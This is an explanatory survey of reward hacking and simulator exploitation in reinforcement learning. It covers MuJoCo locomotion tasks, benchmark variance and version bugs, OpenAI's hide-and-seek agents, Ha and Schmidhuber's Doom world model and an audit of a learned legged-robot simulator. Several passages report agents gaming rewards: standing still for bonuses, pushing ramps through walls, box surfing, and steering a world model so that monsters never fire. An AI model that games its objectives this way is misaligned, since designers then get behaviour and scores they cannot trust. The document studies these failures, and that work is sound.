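Hopper is a single leg with a torso on top. HalfCheetah has a front leg and a back leg. Both move only forwards, backwards, up and down, as if between two panes of glass. Humanoid has two arms and two legs and moves in three dimensions. At each step the policy sets the torques at the joints, and the environment returns

reward = b + wv − c‖a‖²

where b is a survival bonus for staying upright, v is the forward speed in metres per second, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared torques, a measure of effort. Humanoid also loses a little reward for hard contact with the ground. The default settings come from the documentation pages for the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Half Cheetah* and *Humanoid*:

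| | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torques the policy sets | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| Survival bonus b per step | 1 | none | 5 |
| Weight on speed w | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Weight on effort c | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Episode ends early if | the torso drops below 0.7 m or tilts more than 0.2 radians (11°) | never | the torso's height leaves the range 1.0 to 2.0 m |
| Full episode of 1,000 steps | 8 seconds | 50 seconds | 15 seconds |

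A simulated humanoid that stands still for a whole episode earns 5,000 points, minus a penalty of at most 272 for effort. Walking at 1 metre per second adds only 1,250. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) therefore objected to the scores at which other papers counted the task as learned. One paper used a threshold of 2,500 points, which a humanoid can earn by standing for half an episode. Another used 5,280, which requires an average speed of only about 0.2 metres per second if the penalty is ignored. Mania and colleagues used 6,000, which still requires only 0.8 metres per second on the same assumption.

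The survival bonus gives the robot a reason to stay upright. A robot that can't yet walk may lose more reward for effort than it gains for speed, so without the bonus it could limit its losses by falling over at once and ending the episode. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, recounts a colleague's similar experience with an agent learning to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. Since the agent was mostly collecting negative rewards, it learned to leave as quickly as possible.

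### Gaits that nobody wanted

Mania and colleagues found that the bonus could also prevent a robot from learning to walk. Their algorithm calculated the torques by multiplying the robot's observations by a table of numbers, without a neural network. To learn, it tried small random changes to the table in both directions and moved the table towards the changes that scored better. With the bonus, the algorithm found policies that made the robot stand still for 1,000 steps, because most changes that might have led to walking made it fall early and lose its bonus. Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during training and restored it for the final test. The best humanoids then averaged over 11,500 points, the highest score reported at the time.

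Their method needed so little computation that they could run it 100 times on each task, changing only the random seed. Some of the humanoids hopped on one leg, some walked backwards and others moved in a swirling motion. These gaits appeared in the runs that learned more slowly. Researchers at the time could easily have missed these gaits, because most papers reported fewer than ten runs.

The HalfCheetah in one of Irpan's videos travels forward while lying on its back. Irpan guesses that the robot first learned to fall forward because, while moving at random, it got more reward for that than for standing still. In his account, it then found that one strong push turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more reward. Once it was regularly landing on its back, finding a way to move from there was easier than learning to get up and run. HalfCheetah has no termination condition,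 so the robot could stay on its back for the rest of the episode.

Irpan calls this a poor local optimum, a behaviour that small changes only make worse even though a much better one exists. He reserves the term "reward hacking" for clever solutions that earn more than the intended one. He gives no score for the robot, but on his account running would have earned more. The distinction affects the remedy, because better exploration could have helped the HalfCheetah, whereas the CoastRunners boat already earned more by circling than by finishing the race.

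Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) found similar behaviour in two other tasks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, could earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing, and three of the four algorithms they tested averaged less than that. On Hopper, the DDPG algorithm learned only to survive until time ran out, which earns about 1,000 points from the bonus alone. In both cases a rising learning curve looked like progress, and they recommend publishing videos of the learned behaviour alongside the scores.

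A different simulator can also change the gait. According to *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023), the HalfCheetah in Brax, another physics simulator, usually pushed itself along with its back knee, while the MuJoCo version ran on its feet. The researchers ran more physics steps for each action so that the robot would cover a reasonable distance in fewer actions, which made the knee-pushing worse. They don't explain why the gaits differed between the two simulators.

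Penalties can discourage such gaits. *FlowOpt Policy* (2026) uses a HalfCheetah task that penalises a low torso and tilting. It also shortens the episode to 100 steps and reports average speed minus average penalties. Before penalties, a robot running at 5 metres per second would score about 5 on this scale and about 5,000 on the standard one.

### What the height cutoff hides

Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed Humanoid's termination condition, a height cutoff, in work connected with a 2024 paper, and described the result to Dharna and colleagues. Their algorithm searched for many different gaits, even ones that scored poorly at first, and sorted them by the proportion of time each foot touched the ground. A value of 1 meant the foot never left the ground, and the team assumed a value of 0 for both feet was impossible. Without the cutoff, the humanoid immediately fell over and used its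 hips to push itself along, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

The cutoff normally saves computing time, because a fallen robot rarely makes further progress. It also makes learning easier. Many algorithms estimate an action's value from the reward that follows it in the rest of the episode. Suppose a humanoid walks well for ten seconds, then falls and thrashes about, incurring penalties for effort. The thrashing lowers the estimated value of the good steps that came before it. If the episode ends at the fall, those steps keep their high value, and the algorithm reinforces them.

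But the torso-height cutoff also rules out every gait with a low torso, even those that work. A humanoid walks upright in the standard task partly because the environment prevents it from doing anything else for long. The reward formula has terms for speed, effort and survival, but none for how the humanoid uses its feet. The agent also gets no practice at recovering from a fall, a skill that a physical robot may need.

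Nothing in Batra's account of this case points to a bug in the physics engine, although Dharna and colleagues group it with agents that exploited such bugs. A person can also shuffle along on their hips. This behavior resembles that of the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows, which also surprised its designers without breaking the simulated physics.

The account gives neither the humanoid's speed nor its score, so it doesn't establish that gliding on the hips scores higher than walking. Under Gymnasium's current reward, it probably wouldn't. A humanoid with its torso below 1 metre no longer receives the survival bonus of 5, even if the cutoff is switched off. To make up for this, it would have to travel 4 metres per second faster than an upright one. A high score mattered less for Batra's algorithm, which was collecting unusual gaits.

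### Random seeds and implementations

A simulated robot's score also depends on chance and on details of the learning code. Henderson and colleagues trained the TRPO algorithm on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test of the difference gave p = 0.0016.

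Both groups used the same algorithm, so the test found a difference where none existed. A suitable test would do this only about once in 600 comparisons. Henderson and colleagues may have shown an unusually uneven split, or the test may not suit learning curves. Either way, a researcher who compared two algorithms with five runs each could have drawn the wrong conclusion. The follow-up *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that Henderson and colleagues' paper and all the papers they reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

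They also compared three published implementations of TRPO, using the same network size and settings as far as possible. These are the average scores over five runs, with standard errors, after 2 million steps:

| TRPO code | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original code (2015) | 2,674 ± 227 | 1,939 ± 140 |
| rllab (2016) | 1,303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
| OpenAI Baselines (2017) | 2,828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |

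The OpenAI code did slightly better than the original on Hopper but scored only about a tenth as much on HalfCheetah. A paper that used the OpenAI code as the baseline for a new algorithm could have reported a large improvement on HalfCheetah that came mostly from the choice of code. A larger policy network lowered the HalfCheetah score of another algorithm, PPO, from 2,201 to −1,180.

Even with the same code, the best algorithm depended on the robot. DDPG averaged 5,037 on HalfCheetah, well ahead of the other three algorithms, but came last on Hopper with 1,632. Henderson and colleagues attribute the poor Hopper result to the robot's instability, because the random actions DDPG uses to explore can easily make it fall. They consider it unfair to report only HalfCheetah results for such an algorithm.

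When Mania and colleagues ran their own method with 100 random seeds, it succeeded in about 70% of runs on most of the tasks, but in only 20% on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. They had chosen the method's settings using three seeds, the number that many papers then reported.

### Three versions of Hopper

DeepMind has its own set of MuJoCo tasks, the DeepMind Control Suite, which also includes a Hopper. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) tested whether an algorithm that does well on one Hopper also does well on the other. DeepMind's robot has one more joint than Gym's. In DeepMind's version, the reward always lies between 0 and 1, and the episode continues after a fall, although a fallen robot earns nothing. To see how much the termination condition mattered, Voelcker and colleagues added a third version, the Gym task with termination switched off.

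The study ran three algorithms with 30 seeds each. SAC learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model of how the robot moves. On the Gym version, MBPO and ALM did at least as well as SAC. On DeepMind's version, they earned no reward, while SAC struggled but learned something. A researcher might therefore have recommended a model-based algorithm after testing only on Gym, but would have chosen SAC after testing only on DeepMind's suite.

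Voelcker and colleagues had suspected that termination explained most of the difference, but their third version did not support this. Switching termination off in Gym hurt MBPO, while SAC and ALM scored about as well as before. Not all model-based algorithms fail, since the newer TD-MPC2 does well on DeepMind's Hopper.

Voelcker and colleagues also tested DIAYN, an algorithm that receives no reward from the task and tries to learn a set of "skills" that a classifier can tell apart. In the original Gym experiments, the skills were various ways of moving. On DeepMind's Hopper, the robot went straight into a different fixed pose for each skill and stayed there. They attribute this to the missing termination condition. This is plausible because motionless poses are easy to tell apart and a robot that topples in Gym loses the rest of its episode. However, they compared DIAYN only across the two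 suites, whose robots also differ, so the extra joint may have contributed.

Although the two Hoppers were never meant to be identical, the result weakens the case for treating a good Hopper score as evidence that an algorithm can control legged robots in general. Castro found a similar problem in Atari, where the ranking of DQN and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, can change with the choice of games.

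### The contact-force fault

The Gym tasks have gone through six versions, numbered 0 to 5. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* describes the changes. Version 1 corrected several configuration errors, version 2 moved to a newer simulator interface, version 3 let users modify the tasks, and version 4 moved to the interface that DeepMind released after buying MuJoCo. Version 5 fixed a number of bugs. In one, a two-legged robot had a friction setting of 1.9 on its left foot and 0.9 on its right, so its best gait may well have been lopsided. The robot models date from about 2012, and their maintainers say the models are unrealistic.

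A fault affecting two of the simulated robots, Humanoid and the four-legged Ant, went uncorrected for years. For both robots, the policy receives measurements of the forces of contact with the ground, and the reward penalizes large ones. In June 2019 a GitHub user, pratikac, reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that the last 84 of Ant's 111 observed values were always zero, even though the robot was standing on the ground. A reply traced the problem to MuJoCo 2.0, which had stopped running the function that calculates these forces unless a model contained force sensors. The Gym code had not changed to match. The simulated robots still collided with the ground, but the agent could no longer observe the forces and was no longer penalized for them.

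Gym's maintainers decided to stay with the older MuJoCo. Some people continued to use the newer one, and in February 2022 JamesKCS ran 10 million random steps without seeing a non-zero contact force (*Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*).

Users disagreed about what this meant for published results. One argued that scores from different MuJoCo versions could not be compared, but that a comparison between algorithms on the same version was as valid as any other. Another worried that an algorithm might win under MuJoCo 2.0 and lose under the older version. The Hopper results make this concern reasonable, although nobody in the discussion gave an example of such a reversal involving contact forces.

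Humanoid's robot model changed slightly in Gym release 0.21, but its version labels stayed the same. According to the documentation, training results from before and after that release are not comparable. Two papers could therefore both report scores on "Humanoid-v3" but have used slightly different robots.

### One motion with two scores

In version 4 of Humanoid, a bug made the contact penalty zero at every step. Version 5 restored it:

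contact penalty = 0.0000005 × F²

where F² is the sum of the squared contact forces, and the penalty cannot exceed 10 per step. (The formula in the documentation applies this limit to F² instead, which would make the penalty negligible, but the list of settings on the same page applies it to the penalty.)

Suppose that a humanoid scores 6,000 in version 4 and that F² averages 1 million over its 1,000 steps. The penalty would be 0.5 per step, or 500 in total, so exactly the same movements would score 5,500 in version 5. If a new algorithm scored 5,800 in version 5, a reader who compared this with the published 6,000 would conclude that the new algorithm was worse, when it is 300 points better under the repaired reward.

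Researchers cannot correct the old score from the published number alone, because papers don't normally report F², so they have to run the old policy again. Version 5 also removed 28 values that were always zero from Humanoid's observations, so a network trained on the old 376 values needs an adjustment before it can take the new 348 as input. The old policy would still be at a disadvantage, because it learned to walk when hard landings carried no penalty. For a fair comparison, researchers have to train both algorithms in the same version.

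The Farama Foundation recommends version 5 but keeps versions 2 to 4 available, labelled "Maintained for reproducibility". *Mujoco (gym)*, the documentation for the EnvPool library, describes a setting that restores the observations from before version 5. Henderson and colleagues and Mania and colleagues both used version 1, which Gymnasium no longer includes, so repeating their experiments requires old software.

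Keeping the task's code unchanged does not guarantee identical results either. MuJoCo's behaviour varies slightly between releases because changes in the order of its arithmetic operations affect rounding. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore calls for running several seeds, measuring how much the results vary, and saving enough information to rerun each one, and does not define reproducibility as getting exactly the same numbers.

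## OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents

In 2019 OpenAI used MuJoCo, the physics engine behind the walking robots, to simulate a game of hide-and-seek between two teams of agents. The researchers, led by Bowen Baker, wanted to see whether competition would teach agents to use objects as tools without being rewarded for using them. The agents learned to build shelters and climb ramps. They also learned to run away across an endless floor, push ramps through walls and ride around on boxes. The team stopped the agents from running away but kept the box-riding, which it reported as one of six stages of strategy.

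### The rules

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an arena with randomly placed fixed walls and rooms, and with boxes and ramps that the agents can move. Each team has one to three agents. An agent moves by applying a force to itself. It can grab a nearby object and take it along, or lock an object in place so that the other team cannot move it.

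A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 40%, or 96 steps, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns anything, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets 1 point if all the hiders are out of sight and loses 1 if a seeker can see any of them. Each seeker gets the opposite score. An agent also loses 10 points if it leaves a square 18 metres wide.

Both teams learn by playing against each other, so whenever one finds a better strategy, the other has to find a way to counter it. The researchers call this an "autocurriculum" because the agents create harder tasks for each other without anyone designing a series of lessons.

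### Six stages of strategy

The first five counts below come from the paper. The last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019), which also puts the fifth stage slightly later, at almost 390 million games.

| Stage | Games played so far | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | from the start | Hiders run away and seekers follow |
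| 2. Forts | 25 million | Hiders shut themselves in with boxes and walls |
| 3. Ramps | 100 million | Seekers push a ramp to the fort, climb it and jump in |
| 4. Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| 5. Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers ride on a box to the fort |
| 6. Surf defence | 458 million | Hiders lock the boxes before the seekers can use them |

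The forts and ramps would work in a real room, where a heavy box can block a doorway and a person can climb a ramp to get over a wall. The first four stages did not surprise the researchers, who suspected after the fourth that the agents had nothing more to learn. About 270 million games later, the seekers began to "surf", moving around the arena while standing on top of a box.

The team's default set-up took 132.3 million games to reach the fourth stage, so the counts in the table are approximate. Those games contained 31.7 billion steps and took 34 hours, or over 1,000 games a second.

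A group with less computing power could have run the same code and seen forts and ramps but no box surfing. OpenAI reports that agents trained with smaller batches, which base each update of the neural network on less experience, never reached the fourth stage in the number of games allowed. Agents also went through fewer stages when the arena varied less from game to game.

### Running away for ever

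In early versions of the game, the floor had no edge. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders used their head start to pick up a movable wall and run backwards with it, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The seekers could never catch up, so the hiders always won. Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's video captions says that hiders learned endless running only "in rare cases". The two accounts are compatible if hiders learned the trick in few training runs but always won once they had learned it.

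The physics was sound here. Running away while hidden behind a board is possible on a real plain, and it satisfies the rule that hiders should stay out of sight. The designers had assumed the game would take place in a limited area. According to Dharna and colleagues, the designers added walls around the arena and the penalty for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues presume the penalty was a backup in case the agents got past the walls.

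The agent presumably loses 10 points at every step it spends outside, ten times what it can gain there. With only a single deduction of 10, running away would remain an excellent strategy, because a hider that stays out of sight for the whole game earns 144 points and would still have 134.

### Pushing ramps through walls

Hiders also found a way to remove ramps from the arena. When they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. This served the same purpose as locking the ramps at the edge in the fourth stage, but it depended on the simulator letting a solid object pass through a wall.

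Walls in the MuJoCo physics engine are slightly soft. *Computation*, a chapter of MuJoCo's current documentation, explains that two bodies may overlap a little, and that the engine then calculates a force to push them apart. MuJoCo's developers chose this deliberately, because real materials deform when they touch and a soft model makes the contact forces faster to calculate. MuJoCo does not allow perfectly hard contact, because its equations would then have no unique solution when run backwards, from a motion to the forces behind it.

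The documentation's formulas give a rough idea of how far an object sinks in. For a single contact, the acceleration of the object is approximately

a = d × (−bv − kr) + (1 − d) × p

where p is the acceleration that the push would cause if there were no wall, and v is the speed at which the surfaces separate. The distance r between the surfaces is negative when they overlap. The numbers b and k set the damping and stiffness of the contact, and d, which lies between 0 and 1, sets its strength. Suppose that an agent leans steadily on a ramp and the ramp has stopped moving. Then a and v are both zero, and

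depth of overlap = (1 − d) × (size of p) ÷ (d × k)

The overlap would disappear only if d were 1, a hard contact that MuJoCo does not allow. With d = 0.9, k = 2,500 per second squared and a push that would otherwise accelerate the ramp at 10 metres per second squared, the ramp sinks 0.44 millimetres into the wall. If the push is ten times as strong, the ramp sinks 4.4 millimetres.

A steady push is therefore unlikely to be enough, which may be why the angle mattered. A moving ramp can sink deeper into a wall between two steps of the simulation, as Cheney's soft robots sank into the ground, and in a corner it presses on two walls at once. If the overlap becomes deep enough, the shortest way to separate the ramp from the wall may be out through the far side. The engine would then push the ramp out of the arena instead of back into it. This explanation is inferred from how such engines generally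 work, since OpenAI says in its caption only that the hiders abused the contact physics.

According to Packt Hub, seekers could also exploit ramps, launching themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The cause may be similar, with the engine forcing overlapping bodies apart too strongly, but Packt Hub's caption does not include an explanation.

In a simpler version of the game, the researchers also penalised agents for taking objects outside the arena. The penalty removes the benefit of pushing a ramp through a wall, but the simulator still allows it.

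DeepMind bought MuJoCo in 2021. The announcement, *Opening up a physics simulator for robotics* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool et al., 2021), credited Sims with first observing that an optimising agent quickly exploits a simulator's departures from reality. It contrasted MuJoCo with simulators made for games and films, which may ignore gyroscopic forces or change an object's velocity directly. MuJoCo avoids both shortcuts, but the hiders had found an inaccuracy in how it simulates contacts two years earlier.

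### Surfing on boxes

The hiders defended their fort by locking the ramps in place, but seekers could still climb a locked ramp. The seekers learned to bring a box to the ramp, walk up the ramp and step onto the box, which was too high to climb from the floor. They then grabbed the box they were standing on and moved it across the arena to the fort, able to see over the walls as they went.

The first half of this plan would work anywhere. The ride would not, because of how the agents moved. Let F be the force that a seeker applies to itself, R the friction between the box and the floor, and m and M the masses of the seeker and the box. Once the seeker has grabbed the box, the two move together with

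acceleration in the simulator = (F − R) ÷ (m + M)

provided that F is greater than R. A person standing on a real box can only push against the box. The box pushes back just as hard, so for the two together the forces cancel:

force on person and box = F − F = 0

A person standing on a light box might shuffle it along by jerking it, but could not glide across a room on it. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues explain that agents in the simulator could do this because they could move together with a box whether or not they were touching the ground.

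The surfing came from the way OpenAI moved its agents, although Dharna and colleagues call it a bug in the physics simulator. MuJoCo adds up whatever forces the user specifies, and some of these, such as the jets and propellers mentioned in its documentation, legitimately have nothing to push against. OpenAI moved each agent with a force of this kind, which made no difference while the agents stayed on the floor. Switching the force off whenever an agent's feet left the ground would have ended the surfing without any change to MuJoCo.

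The researchers left it in. The hiders found their own answer in the sixth stage, when they spent the preparation time locking the boxes.

### A failure of the environment or a success of the learning method

OpenAI highlighted the surfing in its publicity. In a Twitter announcement quoted by The Sociable, it said that the agents ended up using tools to "break our simulated physics". Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected box surfing but found it exciting. According to the magazine, the researchers saw such surprises as proof that their system could discover tasks beyond what anyone had expected.

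There is a good argument that surfing reflects well on the learning algorithm. Nobody rewarded the seekers for touching a box, and the designers did not know that surfing was possible, so they could not have steered the agents towards it. Surfing also takes several steps in the right order, and the seekers earn nothing extra until the last one. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point more generally, calling a loophole good news for anyone testing a learning algorithm.

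OpenAI also compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents rewarded for reaching situations they had rarely seen before. The agents rewarded for novelty moved objects around with no apparent purpose, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. This comparison relies on observing the agents' behaviour, but it supports the claim that competition led the hide-and-seek agents to use objects purposefully.

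The argument for calling the agents' behavior a failure is that the designers wanted something else. Dharna and colleagues write that the team hoped for strategies a human player might try, without exploiting flaws in the physics engine. They list the experiment under weaknesses of the environment because the researchers stopped the agents from running away by changing the environment as well as the reward. The original paper partly supports this view. It presents box surfing as the fifth stage of strategy, but its discussion lists surfing and running away among "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should not allow.

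Both readings can be right because they answer different questions. Box surfing is as good evidence as fort building that the training method keeps finding new strategies, and perhaps better, because no one had foreseen it. Forts and ramps are better evidence for OpenAI's larger hope that competition in realistic physics will teach agents skills that are useful elsewhere. Box surfing is poor evidence for that, because the seeker has learned to move the box it is standing on, which wouldn't work outside this simulator.

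OpenAI tested whether the trained agents could use their skills in new tasks, such as building a shelter outside the game. The trained agents did better than untrained ones on many of the tests, but the gains in learning speed and final score were small. The researchers suspected that the agents had learned the skills in a form too specific to the game to reuse easily.

Outside experts were divided. Danny Lange of the game software company Unity Technologies found the tool use impressive. Wojciech Jaśkowski of the Swiss AI company Nnaisense saw no groundbreaking methods and asked why anyone should be surprised after similar successes in Dota and StarCraft. Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to produce agents that can solve new problems. The hide-and-seek agents look more like agents fitted to one niche,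 since they played 458 million games in one kind of arena.

The choice to leave the fault in also affected the main result. If the agents had been able to push only while standing on the floor, the fifth stage could not have occurred, and the hiders would have had no reason to develop the sixth. The paper would have reported only four stages, none of which had surprised the researchers, unless the agents had discovered something else.

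## Agents trained inside learned world models

The seekers in OpenAI's hide-and-seek environment could ride on boxes because the programmers made seekers move by a force that worked even when they weren't on the floor. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what an environment will do next, rather than following rules that programmers wrote. Researchers train a policy inside this network instead of in the environment itself. The policy learns whatever behavior scores well under the network's predictions, even where those predictions are wrong.

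### How a world model becomes a simulator

Researchers first record a game or a robot in action, storing each observation, the action that followed and the next observation. They then train a network to predict the next observation from what came before, and usually also the reward or the end of the episode. After training, the network can run without the recording. The policy chooses an action, the network predicts the result, and the next prediction starts from that result. Researchers call this imagined sequence a rollout.

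World models are attractive for tasks that are hard to simulate by hand. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) gives folding a T-shirt and the movement of gravel in a bag as examples. Like other simulators, world models let agents make mistakes safely and can repeat a test exactly. But their realism depends on what is in the recordings they learn from.

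*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the approach to a 1990 design by Jürgen Schmidhuber. It credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Schmidhuber with first making it work at scale on images.

### Monsters that never fired

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) used a task from VizDoom, a version of the video game Doom for AI research. The player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average score of 750 counts as solving the task.

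Their agent had three components:

- V, for vision, compresses each frame of the game into 64 numbers.
- M, for memory, predicts the next 64 numbers and whether the player is about to die. It bases this on the current 64 numbers, the player's action and its own hidden state, a set of numbers that summarises the game so far.
- C, the controller, is the policy. It has only 1,088 weights, which it uses to turn V's 64 numbers and M's hidden state into a move.

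Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train a vision model, V, and a memory model, M. They gave M the same software interface as a Gym environment and evolved a controller, C, inside it to survive for as long as possible. C didn't have to process images during this training because M's predictions were already compressed. They then moved C to the real game.

"World Models" reports that in early experiments, the controller learned to move so that the monsters in a learned model of the game Doom fired no fireballs during some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear, which no player can do in the real game. This was a simulation shortcut. The model had learned only roughly how monsters behave, and did not even keep their number constant, so the controller could find sequences of moves for which the model wrongly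 predicted no fireballs.

C's access to M's hidden state made these sequences easier to find. The hidden state helps determine what M predicts next, and each of C's moves changes it. C could therefore learn which hidden states led to fireballs and how to steer M away from them. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the internal memory of the game engine. In the real game, M still ran alongside and C still received its hidden state, but changing that state did not affect the monsters.

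### Scores inside the model and in the real game

Ha and Schmidhuber made the exploit harder by adding randomness. M predicts a set of possible next frames with probabilities, so it can represent both a monster that fires and one that waits. Raising a setting called the temperature makes M sample unlikely outcomes more often, while at a low temperature it almost always samples the most likely one. Sticky actions in Atari similarly make a carefully timed sequence unreliable.

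They trained C at five temperatures and tested it in 100 real games each time. The figures after ± show how much the scores varied:

| Temperature | Score inside M | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves | – | 210 ± 108 |

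At the two lowest temperatures, the controller scored almost the maximum inside the world model but did slightly worse than random moves in the real game. At 0.10, the world model never sampled the less likely outcome in which a fireball forms, so the monsters failed to fire whatever the controller did, and it needed no trick to survive. At 1.15, the world model was harder than the real game, with fireballs that moved unpredictably and occasional deaths for no visible reason, and the controller did better in the real game than in the model. At 1.30, the world model was so hard that the controller learned less, although its scores in the real game were more consistent.

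A researcher who saw only the scores inside M would have picked the agent trained at temperature 0.10, which did worst of the five in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber identified 1.15 as the best setting by testing the agents in the real game. Adjusting the temperature therefore reduces the problem, but a realistic test is still needed.

### How far small errors can add up

A standard result in reinforcement learning theory, the simulation lemma, limits how wrong a world model can be about a policy. Suppose that the rewards are correct and lie between 0 and R. For each state and action, the total variation distance between the model's prediction and the truth is the amount of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If this distance is never more than e, the policy's value, meaning its expected discounted reward, can be wrong by up to

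γ × e × R ÷ (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves a bound of this kind by adding up the errors of single steps. The future from any state is worth at most R ÷ (1 − γ), so putting a share e of the probability on the wrong states changes the expected future by at most eR ÷ (1 − γ). That future starts one step later, which brings in the factor γ. The error can recur at every step, and the discounted steps add up to 1 ÷ (1 − γ).

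With γ = 0.99, e = 0.001 and R = 1, the bound is 9.9 out of a possible 100, so an error of one part in a thousand per step can distort the score by almost a tenth of the maximum.

The formula overstates the danger when errors are larger. With e = 0.02 it gives 198, although no score can be wrong by more than 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the usual proof counts the same probability as misplaced again and again. Their corrected bound for a model with accurate rewards of at most 1 is

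1 ÷ (1 − γ) − 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − e))

The bound is 9.0 for e = 0.001 and 66 for e = 0.02, and they show that no smaller bound is possible. In an example of the worst case, a robot earns 1 point for every step it stays upright. In the model it never falls, so its policy is worth 100 points. In reality it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling at each step and earns nothing afterwards, so the policy is worth 91.

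These bounds compare one policy's performance in two environments. When an agent is trained inside the model, the model also affects which policy is selected, and Lobel and Parr show that this can double the loss. The model may overestimate the selected policy's score by 9 points and underestimate the best policy's score by 9, so the selected policy may score 18 points below the best one in the real environment.

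The value of e must also hold for every state and action, but researchers usually measure a model's error on recorded ones. Ha and Schmidhuber trained M on random play, so its error on those games is weak evidence of its error in the situations C learned to create.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. For environments with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that a model is exploitable unless it ranks all possible policies exactly as the real environment does or gives them all the same score. The two policies in a reversed pair may be almost equally good, so the result is less alarming than the title suggests. The paper acknowledges this and works out when a model can avoid larger reversals.

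### Short rollouts, ensembles and penalties

One remedy is to shorten the agent's planning horizon. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a "safe horizon", the largest value of 1 ÷ (1 − γ) at which no reversal can exceed a chosen size in both environments. With e = 0.001, limiting reversals to 1 point requires a horizon of at most about 33 steps. At a horizon of 100 steps, the theory can rule out only reversals of more than 9 points.

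Researchers can also shorten the rollouts. They start each one from a real recorded state, run the model for a few steps, and then start again from another recorded state. By Lobel and Parr's reasoning, a model with e = 0.001 has misplaced at most 0.5% of the probability after 5 steps, but up to 9.5% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. But a short rollout leaves out the distant consequences of an action, so the designer needs a second network to estimate the remaining reward, and that estimate can also be wrong.

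An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. They tend to agree where they have plenty of data and to disagree where they have little. The designer can use this to keep the policy away from unfamiliar situations by giving it

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × disagreement

where λ sets how much caution to impose. If a trick earns 1 point at a step but the models disagree by 0.6, a λ of 2 turns the gain into a loss of 0.2. Another method, MOReL, ends the imagined episode when uncertainty is high. Neither helps when all the models make the same mistake, because they then agree on a wrong prediction. A large λ can also discourage the policy from doing anything at all.

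### An audit of a learned simulator for the ANYmal D robot

*Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) describes a network that predicts the movements of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. The paper reports that policies trained in the network worked on the physical robot and on a Unitree G1 humanoid. A follow-up by the same team added an ensemble of five predictors and a penalty for disagreement among them. The team released its code, a recording and one trained network.

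Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tested this system in experiments that ended in November 2026. Singh, an independent researcher in India who worked mostly on a 2017 laptop, trained new simulators on the released recording, trained policies inside them, and built a separate MuJoCo model of the robot to test those policies. The original team's walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in that model, which suggests that the test was fair.

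The recording has 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of a robot trotting without falling. In three simulators trained on this data, at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. When Singh ran the same policies in MuJoCo, the robot fell in all 80 episodes. Even when Singh gave the simulators the true movements leading up to a fall, they predicted the fall within a fifth of a second in no more than 12% of cases.

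As in the Doom experiment, the policies with higher scores in the learned simulators performed worse outside them. The three that always fell had earned 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 in their simulators, while a policy trained in the released network had earned 2.07 and fell in 10% of its MuJoCo episodes. The failed policies had moved 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the original team's policy did. Singh concludes that training had led the policies into situations where the simulator's errors favoured them.

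This does not show that the original method fails, because Singh's simulators were trained on 0.13% as much data as Li and colleagues report using, and these three had no penalty for uncertainty. But the problem remained in a rebuilt version with both the ensemble and the penalty, where one policy stood still and another fell in every episode.

Singh then generated 6 million rows of data in MuJoCo, partly from worse policies and random motion, and trained a larger simulator on them. In this simulator, the penalty outweighed anything the robot could earn by walking, so the policy learned to end its imagined episodes at once, and their average length fell from 228 steps to 1. Irpan's colleague had seen the same behavior when an agent that was losing reward learned to walk out of the room. Singh traced part of the failure to design mistakes in the new simulator, including too little training.

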